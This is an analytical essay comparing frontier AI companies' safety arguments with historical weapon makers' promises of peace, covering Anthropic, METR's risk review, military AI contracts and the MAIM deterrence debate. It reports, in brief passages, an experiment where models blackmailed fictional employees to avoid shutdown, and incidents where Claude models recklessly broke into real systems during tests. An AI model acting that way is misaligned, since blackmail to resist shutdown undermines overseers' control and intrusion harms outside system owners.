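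Anthropic's answer is a "race to the top", in which its example pushes competitors to do better. *Making AI systems you can rely on* names starting such a race as one of the company's values. There is some evidence that it works. Amodei reports that other companies have adopted parts of Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a model on a written set of principles. Anthropic also tests its rivals' models and publishes unfavorable results about its own. In one experiment, Claude sometimes blackmailed fictional employees who were going to shut it down, and models from the other major developers often did the same. The company supported laws in California, New York and Illinois that make frontier developers disclose their safety practices.

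But Amodei also writes that some companies have shown "disturbing negligence" about the sexualisation of children in their models, which makes him doubt they will handle worse risks well. He thinks only legislation will change how they behave.

The safety research has produced results, though not always by studying frontier models. In August 2026 Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported, in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, that AI agents at Anthropic had reduced ten kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and flattery, in small public models. The agents' best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced human researchers. Studying these models did not require a frontier company, but building agents good enough to do the research probably did.

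Progress on understanding how models work internally has been more mixed. Jack Lindsey writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's researchers have struggled to explain fully how a model works, but have had more success with tools that translate its internal activity into text. Monitors based on such tools now run on Anthropic's products, but the team doesn't think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

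The best outside check came in October 2026, when METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour their makers did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was true as of July, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than it had appeared.

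Safety of this kind disappears as the models improve, and Anthropic is improving them as fast as it can. But METR could write the review only because Anthropic had shown it the material that counted against the company. A developer that cared less might not have let METR in, and outsiders would not know how weak the monitoring was.

### Holding back

Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level of ability only "if safety standards can be met". It made that commitment that September, in a policy that required stronger safeguards for more capable models. It also said that if it found AI could not be made safe, it would "sound the alarm" and help the world's institutions to prevent dangerous systems.

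Anthropic has sometimes held models back. In April 2026 it decided not to offer the general public Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Instead, it gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems first.

The promise about development has weakened, however. *Time* magazine reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to stop training unilaterally if its safeguards were not ready. It would now consider a delay if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. Jared Kaplan, its chief scientist, argued that stopping would help nobody if competitors carried on. OpenAI had made a similar exception in April 2025, when it said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

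These rules are reasonable for one company but work badly when several follow them. If two developers are weeks apart and each will delay only when it is clearly ahead, each can believe the other is about to overtake it, so neither delays. Quartz took Amodei's January essay to mean that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down.

Faster AI progress makes this more pressing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (November 2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the speed-up. On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this judgment on what it expected from future models, not on what it had seen current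 ones do.

Two weeks later, *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (Axios, November 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. It said both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

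Outsiders can't judge how well founded the fears are, because the public hasn't seen the models. The argument could be said to be working, since the companies have built dangerous models and not released them. But a company that uses an unreleased model to design its successor still gets much of the benefit, and much of the danger, without selling the model to anyone. A promise to hold back therefore has to cover training and internal use, where the companies have been least willing to commit to limits in advance.

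### Who controls the models

A careful builder also has to keep its creation out of the hands of others, starting with its own government.

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the US Defense Department and a partnership with the data company Palantir, according to The Decoder. Amodei wrote in January 2026 that no democracy should engage in domestic mass surveillance or mass propaganda, and that governments should approach fully autonomous weapons with great caution. Within weeks, Anthropic and the department were in a dispute over the contract. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not lift its limits on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to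 the military's supply chain.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours and said it contained similar limits. The deal drew heavy criticism, and The Decoder thinks Altman's principles were partly a response to it. Anthropic sued over the label, and the first courts to consider the matter disagreed about whether to suspend the label during the litigation.

Anthropic kept its model within the limits it had set, at some sacrifice, which is better evidence of its sincerity than anything in its essays. But the military still got its AI from a competitor that was willing to sign a deal.

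The government can also take a model off the market. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which came back on 1 July. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing, although the president's executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

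In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published the same month, Amodei had himself proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous models. Under his plan, an outside body would test each large model for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The plan included protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. He wrote that AI would soon be too capable to entrust fully to "either governments or companies", and the events of those weeks in June support his view of governments.

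Rivals can also use a leading company's models to improve their own. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. The practice is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have reportedly defended it as a standard technique. In *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (November 2026), Reuters quotes an unnamed American official as saying Washington sees distillation as the main reason the gap between American and Chinese AI has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

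If the official is right, the most worrying rivals are close behind partly because the careful companies went first. Anthropic needs to sell access to Claude to pay for its research, and anyone who can buy access can collect Claude's answers. This weakens the claim that powerful AI is coming anyway, or at least this soon.

Finally, models do not always stay within the bounds their makers set. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt to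 hide what they had done. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests. So the careful company contained its models no better than the others did, though it published a detailed account of what went wrong.

### Racing and abstaining

Critics say companies that make this argument create the race they claim to be responding to. Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, describes a camp in the AI safety community whose members reason that superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is inevitable, so their own group had better build it. Any group that trusts itself more than its rivals can reason like this, and several have, each adding a competitor. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google. People who disagreed with OpenAI's direction founded Anthropic. In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the largest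 models, and in July he announced a new company, xAI, which he said would build a safer kind of AI. A year later OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, started Safe Superintelligence.

Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, also calls Amodei's plan for democracies "fundamentally flawed", whatever one thinks of China. He argues that nobody knows how to control AGI, and that if the first country to build it can't control it, winning the race leaves that country no better off than the losers.

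Amodei does not accept that loss of control is inevitable, or even probable from first principles. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day underestimate how often neat theories about these systems turn out to be wrong. But he does regard misalignment as a real risk, so the two men differ mostly over how likely loss of control is, and the case for racing depends on the answer. A lead is valuable if control is very likely, because the main danger is then that the wrong government gets there first, but it only brings the disaster forward if control is unlikely. METR found that the reassuring evidence comes mostly from the models' limits, so that evidence doesn't settle which of them is right about stronger models.

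Anthropic's defenders answer that if careful people boycotted the race, it would continue without them. The remaining companies would have fewer staff arguing for caution, lawmakers would have no frontier developer telling them that regulation is workable, and METR might have had no risk report to criticise. Rotblat's resignation did not delay the bomb. This is a good case for staying in the race now, but a weaker one for having entered it, because the field Anthropic joined in 2021 had fewer companies and moved more slowly.

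Other critics doubt Anthropic's motives, and The Decoder reports accusations that the company stokes fear to limit competition. Strict rules can protect established companies because newcomers find them harder to afford. Anthropic backed laws that exempt smaller developers, which answers part of the charge, but the exemption doesn't help a challenger that grows large enough to compete seriously. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows the companies closely and writes as TheZvi, was more favourable. He called Amodei's essay "a mild positive update on Anthropic" in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, though he also had serious objections to it.

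Askell and colleagues concede the critics' main point about the race, writing that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing AI quite differently. Anthropic argues that it has to act in the world as it is.

But a company that believes this could still promise publicly to stop if all its serious rivals stopped too, with inspectors to check. It would never have to act on the promise if it is right that the others will never agree, and the promise might help bring about an agreement if it is wrong. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, came close to making this promise in January 2026. When an interviewer at Davos asked whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused, he said he thought so. No leading company has formally committed to such a pause.

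## Where the weapons record fits AI and where it does not

Frontier AI companies rarely promise that their models will end war. Some companies that sell AI to armies promise something similar, and their reasoning is close to that of the nineteenth-century gun makers.

### Palantir and Anduril

Alex Karp runs Palantir, an American company whose software helps armies and police forces to combine data and armies to find targets. In a 2024 *New York Times* interview, quoted in *Welcome to the Era of the AI-Powered War Machine* (Abou-Elias and Hartung, 2026), he said that he wanted less war and that the only way to stop it was "by having the best technology and by scaring the bejabers" out of America's adversaries. In November 2025 he told Axios that Palantir's most important work was to "prevent wars", according to Jain (2025), in *Alex Karp Says Palantir's Most Important Mission Is To 'Prevent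 Wars'*. A year later he was saying that anyone who is against war has to have a strong army. (The source for this is RT's *CEO de Palantir* (2026), from a Russian state outlet, but it fits his other remarks.)

This is the too-terrible argument with one large change. Nobel imagined two army corps that could destroy each other, so that both governments would be afraid, while Karp wants the United States to stay ahead so that only its adversaries are afraid. Cecil Rhodes took the same position as Karp when his gunners mowed down the maize in front of Sigcau. In the attack rule, a one-sided lead raises C for everyone else and lowers it for the United States. Abou-Elias and Hartung, who work at a think tank that favours military restraint, warn that a government that expects AI to spare its own soldiers may be more tempted to go to war.

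Palantir has a partial answer to this. In April 2026 the company posted a 22-point manifesto based on Karp's book *The Technological Republic*. Fortune (2026) reports that the manifesto suggests moving away from an all-volunteer force, so that everyone shares the risk of war. Gatling wanted to expose fewer men to battle, whereas conscription would expose the families of the people who vote for wars. It would raise C for American leaders while the weapons lowered it. But the weapons are already on sale, and Congress shows little sign of wanting to bring back conscription, which ended in 1973.

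The manifesto also uses the responsible-builder argument. According to DW's *Palantir* (2026), it claims that AI weapons are coming anyway, so what matters is "who will build them and for what purpose". The history of Project Maven, the Pentagon's targeting programme, supports the claim that they are coming anyway. Google gave up the contract after its employees protested, but the programme continued with Palantir. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palantir CEO* (2026), written for investors, treats the willingness to do such work as a commercial advantage.

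The manifesto also claims that "the atomic age is ending" and that AI will be the basis of deterrence from now on. James Fearon disagrees in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). He thinks that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of a well-prepared rival's nuclear weapons in a single attack or intercept them all in flight. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random and keep its controls off any network. If he is right, nuclear weapons will remain the main deterrent between great powers.

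Palantir's executives don't seem to agree about how well its products deter. On 12 March 2026, 24/7 Wall St. quoted Karp as saying that America had "regained deterrent capabilities" through this technology. Six days later, in Semafor's *Palantir CTO says US has 'lost deterrence'* (2026), his technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the country had lost it and needed to rebuild its arms industry. Karp may have been talking about software and Sankar about factories. Both claims are reasons to buy more from companies like Palantir, and neither man said what evidence would change his mind.

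When they spoke, the United States was fighting Iran in a war that it and Israel had started. DW reports that Maven supplied data for numerous airstrikes. The war is a poor test of Karp's argument, which is about whether other countries will attack America. It does bear on Abou-Elias and Hartung's worry, but only weakly, because Washington had many reasons for fighting Iran that were unrelated to software.

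Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, relies more on the strong-defence argument. In a TED talk in April 2025, he described an imaginary Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which American forces run out of their best missiles within days. He argued that large numbers of cheap autonomous weapons would deter China from invading. A month later he told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* that the United States should stop being the world's police and become its gun shop, arming allies so they could defend themselves. Fulton made much the same offer to countries with weak navies.

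Luckey's weapons also share a fault with Fulton's torpedoes and Lake's submarines, which is that they can be used to attack as well as defend. Anduril's Barracuda missile, which Taiwan plans to build, can fly more than 500 miles. It could sink an invasion fleet in the Taiwan Strait, which is about 100 miles wide, or hit a port in China. Beijing can't tell from the missile which use Taiwan intends. Still, Taiwan is so much smaller than China that nobody expects it to invade, which makes the defensive claim more believable than it would be from a great power.

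Like Franklin with his balloons, Luckey promises that the new weapons will be cheap. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite his claim that the Pentagon could provide a better defence for perhaps half its trillion-dollar budget if it stopped buying the wrong things. They reply that one drone costs less than a fighter jet, but swarms of drones that an army must keep replacing during a war may not be cheaper.

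Palantir has lately added a promise to protect civilians, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (November 2026). This is closer to John Donne's claim that artillery made wars less bloody. Abou-Elias and Hartung think Palantir's record in Gaza, where its technology has helped Israel bomb faster, refutes any claim that it reduces violence. The company's other critics mostly object to its politics. Cas Mudde, a Dutch scholar of populism, called the manifesto "Technofascism pure!"

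### Lessons people draw from the atomic scientists

Karp compared AI with the atomic bomb in a 2023 *New York Times* essay and concluded that engineers should build AI weapons despite their doubts (Meyer 2023, *Palantir's Alex Karp promotes the A.I. military-industrial complex*). At an intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons in Vienna in April 2024, Austria's foreign minister spoke of "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Unlike Karp, he concluded that governments should agree on limits quickly. Costa Rica's foreign minister, Arnoldo André Tinoco, described one difference from the bomb, which is that students with a 3-D printer and some programming knowledge can now make drones that could cause widespread casualties (Fortune 2024). He predicted that countries would have to write new rules once terrorists had such weapons.

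People who build general AI models make the comparison too. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he consoled himself with "the normal excuse", that somebody else would have done it if he hadn't. Sam Altman, talking to the podcaster Theo Von in July 2025, brought up the Manhattan Project scientists who looked at what they had made and asked what they had done, but he did not conclude that OpenAI should stop. Dario Amodei said in January 2026 that selling advanced chips to China was like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He concludes that whoever is ahead should withhold the materials.

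Karp, the Vienna ministers and Amodei can all appeal to the history of the atomic bomb because they choose different years of it. Karp's case for building resembles Szilard's in 1939, when Szilard feared a German bomb. The Vienna ministers had in mind 1945 and 1946, when scientists wanted international control and didn't get it. Amodei's advice fits the period of the American monopoly on the bomb, which lasted only four years.

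The bomb is also an awkward model for AI research in general. Its makers knew by 1942 what physical process they needed, and a test would show at once whether the bomb worked. Nobody has such a clear design for artificial general intelligence, or a test for it that everybody would accept.

In Scientific American, a mathematician who studies deep learning noted that the Nobel ceremonies of December 2024 honoured both AI research and Nihon Hidankyo, the organisation of Japanese atomic bomb survivors. Earlier committees had also given prizes for the physics that led to the bomb. In *Maybe there's a pattern here?*, the anonymous blogger dynomight tells six stories of inventors, including Gatling, Nobel and Szilard, and what became of their work. One reader commented, "I feel like this is about AI," though the post never mentions it.

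### Frontier AI companies and the weapon makers

Four features of the weapon makers' record recur in the frontier AI companies, some more strongly than others.

AI companies, like the weapon makers, profit from their claims about what they make. Fulton and Gatling sold weapons with a promise of peace. A warning that AI may be catastrophic can also help sales, because investors may infer that the product is powerful and governments that they need a careful supplier. But this explains only part of the companies' behaviour. Maxim never warned his customers that his gun might kill them. Anthropic also refused to lift its limits for the Pentagon, and the weapon inventors almost never left that kind of evidence of a motive other than sales.

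A second likeness is that nobody can check the forecast in advance. Nobel could not show in 1892 how governments would react to weapons that did not exist. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to advanced AI development, makes a related point about AI models. Developers can't predict, for example, how good their next model will be at finding flaws in software, and a finished model can gain abilities later when somebody gives it better tools. Testing models does help a good deal, whereas generals had no way to test a world war. But if the feared disaster never comes, the companies can credit their own care, and sceptics can answer that there was never any danger. The argument over whether nuclear weapons kept the peace has been stuck in the same way for decades.

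Rivals also copy AI faster than they copied guns. The second maker of a weapon was mostly three to six years behind the first. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in AI. A spy who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas one who stole the plans of the Maxim gun would still have needed a factory to build it. Running the stolen model widely does take a great many chips.

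Finally, governments take over the decisions. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon followed the January 2026 operation to capture Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president. The military reportedly used Claude in the operation, and Anthropic reportedly raised the matter with Palantir. Anthropic denied discussing particular operations with any partner, beyond routine technical matters (Fortune, 2026). Either way, the dispute was over whether a supplier may write limits into a contract at all. General Groves gave the Chicago scientists no such choice about the bomb, whereas Anthropic could at least take the government to court.

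The most obvious difference is that the weapon inventors promised peace, while AI leaders warn of catastrophe. AI leaders are less like Gatling than like Bohr and Szilard, who also helped build the thing they warned about. Bohr and Szilard's warnings were mostly accurate, but governments still didn't set up the controls they asked for. Their experience is a reason to doubt that warning people while building will get AI leaders the controls they want, though it is no reason to think AI leaders are naive about the danger.

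AI leaders also say that care will keep people safe, whereas Nobel relied on terror. Terror's failure to prevent war in 1914 is therefore weak evidence about their claim. Care can fail in ways that terror can't, for instance when a careful company loses money to less careful competitors. The atomic bomb project, which continued after the German threat had gone, is better evidence of how care fails than the machine gun.

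Like AI, some earlier technologies used in war had civilian uses. Dynamite was used mostly in mines and tunnels, and aeroplanes now carry billions of passengers. One of dynomight's stories is about a German society founded in 1927 to promote space travel. The army offered it a contract in 1932, and the members refused after a fierce internal argument. The army then hired away some of its best members, beginning with the young Wernher von Braun, and by 1944 V-2 rockets were falling on London.

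Unlike a machine gun, an AI model that fails to bring peace may still have civilian benefits, such as helping to cure diseases. But civilian uses also make arms control harder. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, two of the experts writing with Kreps, observe that nuclear technology has a narrow range of uses and relies on plants that inspectors can see. Civilian and military AI are often the same system, so inspectors would have to look into a country's business and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that would require military AI to carry distinguishing marks, such as special hardware or watermarks, in return for access to markets.

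The last difference is that an AI disaster might have no attacker. When a model acts against its makers' wishes, as the Claude models did when they broke into real systems during tests, no government has weighed p, V and C. A threat to retaliate would not have prevented those break-ins, just as it would not have prevented the false alarm in 1983, when sunlight fooled Soviet satellites. A threat could still influence the people who decide whether to build such a model.

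### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

One proposal tries to make use of exactly that kind of threat. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They called their paper *Superintelligence Strategy* and the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the reasoning, which runs roughly like this:

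1. A state that alone had superintelligence might dominate all others and even escape nuclear deterrence. If it lost control of the system, everyone would be in danger.
2. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully.
3. They could sabotage it, because the work needs enormous data centres that are hard to hide or bury, and most AI companies have poor security.
4. They would therefore threaten to do so, starting with spying and hacking and going on, if necessary, to missile strikes on data centres.
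5. Each state, expecting this, would refrain from racing to superintelligence.

The main trigger would be what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems design their successors with no people involved. To keep the arrangement stable, they recommend agreed inspections, data centres far from cities, and no heavy fortification of AI projects. Under the proposal, each country would leave its own projects open to attack, much as the United States and the Soviet Union left their cities open under the 1972 missile-defence treaty.

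Under the attack rule, MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, since sabotage lowers the chance that a bid for superintelligence succeeds. Suppose a state has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1,000, at a cost of 100. Its expected prize is 500, so it has a strong reason to try. If sabotage cuts its chance to 0.05, the expected prize falls to 50 and the state stays out. But *Superintelligence Strategy* describes the prize as something like world domination. If the prize is worth 10,000, even a 0.05 chance is worth 500, so sabotage would have to cut the chance below 0.01 to deter the state.

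MIRI doubts that sabotage could deter a state from pursuing an AI project. Developers watch training closely and can return to a saved copy if something goes wrong. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably hit only about 11 per cent of the machines it could have reached, and Iran kept enriching uranium for years afterwards, until the United States bombed its plants in 2025. MIRI reports that in war games about AI, American and Chinese players commonly sabotage each other, and both projects continue more slowly. To deter a determined state, a rival would probably have to threaten something beyond the AI project. That is deterrence by punishment, and it carries a greater risk of war.

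Researchers at RAND, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja, raised another difficulty. A state loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it. If the outcomes are the same, the threat of destruction gives the state little reason to stop. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat still slows a state racing to build AI, because it has to spend money on protection. They add that if the state protects itself and refuses to negotiate, its rivals at least learn what it intends.

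Nuclear deterrence needs both sides to be vulnerable, able to strike back, in control of their weapons and led by people who weigh the consequences. Wildeford and Delaney split these conditions into narrower ones and compare MAIM with each.

| What nuclear deterrence has | Wildeford and Delaney's objection | Hendrycks and Khoja's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line, the launch | AI advances gradually, with no single moment to react to | Fully automated AI research is a line, and some vagueness can also deter |
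| Warning of an attack | Projects can hide, and outsiders may misjudge a model's abilities | Today's data centres are huge, and inspections could be added |
| A known attacker | Sabotage is easy to deny | The fear of sabotage deters, whoever carries it out |
| Retaliation that survives and works | Sabotage may fail | MAIM acts before the danger arrives and needs no retaliation |
| Weapons that stay under control | An AI system may act on its own | That is a further reason for rivals to intervene |
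| Shared understanding | Few governments think this way yet | Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

The reply about retaliation is sound within its limits, but anyone who makes it concedes a lot. If a state must act before its rival finishes, waiting is dangerous, as it was with the exposed bombers of the 1950s.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) puts the contrast in a formula. Let I be the cost of a nuclear first strike, π the chance that it destroys all the enemy's weapons, and D the damage if it doesn't. Striking pays only if the prize is worth more than

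V* = (I + (1 − π) × D) / π

With I = 10, D = 10,000 and π = 0.5, the prize must exceed 10,020 for an attack to be worthwhile. If the enemy hides its weapons better and π falls to 0.1, the prize must exceed 90,100. So peace is more secure when weapons are more destructive and when retaliatory weapons are harder to destroy. In the paper's model of the race to AGI, the loser cannot retaliate, and a country that waits does not reduce the chance of a catastrophe. The damage is then the same whether the country races or not, so it does not affect the decision.

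The argument depends mostly on that last assumption. If one country's restraint cut the chance of catastrophe from 20 to 15 per cent, waiting would reduce its expected loss by 0.05 × 10,000 = 500 units, which may be more than the prize is worth. Leaders who believed this would have a reason to hold back even if no one threatened them.

The hardest requirement for deterrence may be seeing what a rival is doing. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argues that counting chips and data centres isn't enough, because better algorithms matter too. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a strong model trained comparatively cheaply. Spies may also see a large purchase of chips for ordinary cloud computing and wrongly conclude that the rival is trying to build superintelligence.

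This could easily happen. Suppose one large AI project in a hundred is a real bid for dominance, and intelligence agencies recognise 90 per cent of the real bids but wrongly flag 5 per cent of the ordinary projects. Out of 1,000 projects, they would flag nine real bids and about fifty ordinary ones. If a government sabotaged every flagged project, more than five in six of its targets would be ordinary. An unnecessary hacking attack is much less terrible than an unnecessary nuclear one, which is why Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to begin with small measures. But *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects become good at resisting hackers, only the threat of missiles will be left.

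Gradual progress also makes the trigger hard to apply. A foreign government reading Anthropic's November notice to investors about AI-accelerated progress would have to decide whether a recursion had begun, was about to begin or was still years away. *Superintelligence Strategy* says inspections should help, but MIRI finds this circular because a state needs a believable threat to get inspectors in, and needs the inspectors to know when to carry it out.

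Hendrycks and Khoja's best general answer is that most of these dangers come from the race itself. Rivals will spy on one another, misjudge one another and consider sabotage with or without a written doctrine, so it is better to discuss the limits beforehand. This is a reason to talk about MAIM, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be stable. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that in every outcome of the game, at least one side would gain by changing course.

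Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, reviews the whole dispute and estimates the probabilities. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect that, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would carry out sabotage that delays American AI by at least six months, and if it did, a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three is about 25 per cent. These estimates are one person's guesses, and the result depends heavily on them. It would be 51 per cent if each estimate were 80 per cent, and about 13 per cent if each were 50.

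The first guess depends partly on Fearon's claim that nuclear deterrence would survive. If China could still destroy American cities, it would have less to fear from American superintelligence and less reason to attack data centres. But Karl Mueller, in the same volume, stresses that leaders act on what they believe. A government that wrongly thinks its missiles are about to become useless may attack anyway.

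Mueller and others at RAND have since proposed calmer strategies. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to discourage attacks on it. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes mutual restraint and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. Both proposals apply the most useful lesson of the missile submarines, that a country that can survive the other side's first move has less reason to move first.

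### Why a list of failed prophecies proves little

Dynomight's six stories are well chosen, which makes them weaker as evidence. The list leaves out inventors who made a similar promise and were right, or whose weapon never mattered. People repeat Gatling's letter because the twentieth century made it ironic.

Suppose a hundred inventors promised that a weapon would reduce war, and twenty were right. If writers retell half of the failures and a tenth of the successes, readers will hear of forty failures and two successes, and will think such promises fail about 95 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 80 per cent. Successes are easy to miss because a prevented war leaves no events to record. Few people remember, for instance, that fear of retaliation probably helped to keep gas bombs off European cities in the Second World War.

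The famous failures are also not independent, because the First World War disappointed Nobel's hopes, Maxim's admirers, Simon Lake and the Wright brothers. If the chance of such a war was one in two, the chance that all four hopes would fail was also about one in two. If each hope had failed independently with the same odds, the chance would have been one in sixteen. The war therefore can't count as four pieces of evidence about how often inventors are wrong.

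The boldness of the promise also matters. A single war disproves the claim that war will become impossible. Hudson Maxim's claim that quick-firing guns save lives and Karp's claim that Palantir prevents wars are far harder to refute.

To estimate how often such promises come true, someone would have to collect every one made in, say, the patents and newspapers of the 1880s, before the outcomes were known, and trace what happened with each weapon. Nobody seems to have done this. The old cases are more useful as examples of how a promise can fail. One well-documented case is enough to show that a government may keep its soldiers when it buys Gatling's guns, or that scientists may go on building a bomb after the rival they feared has dropped out.
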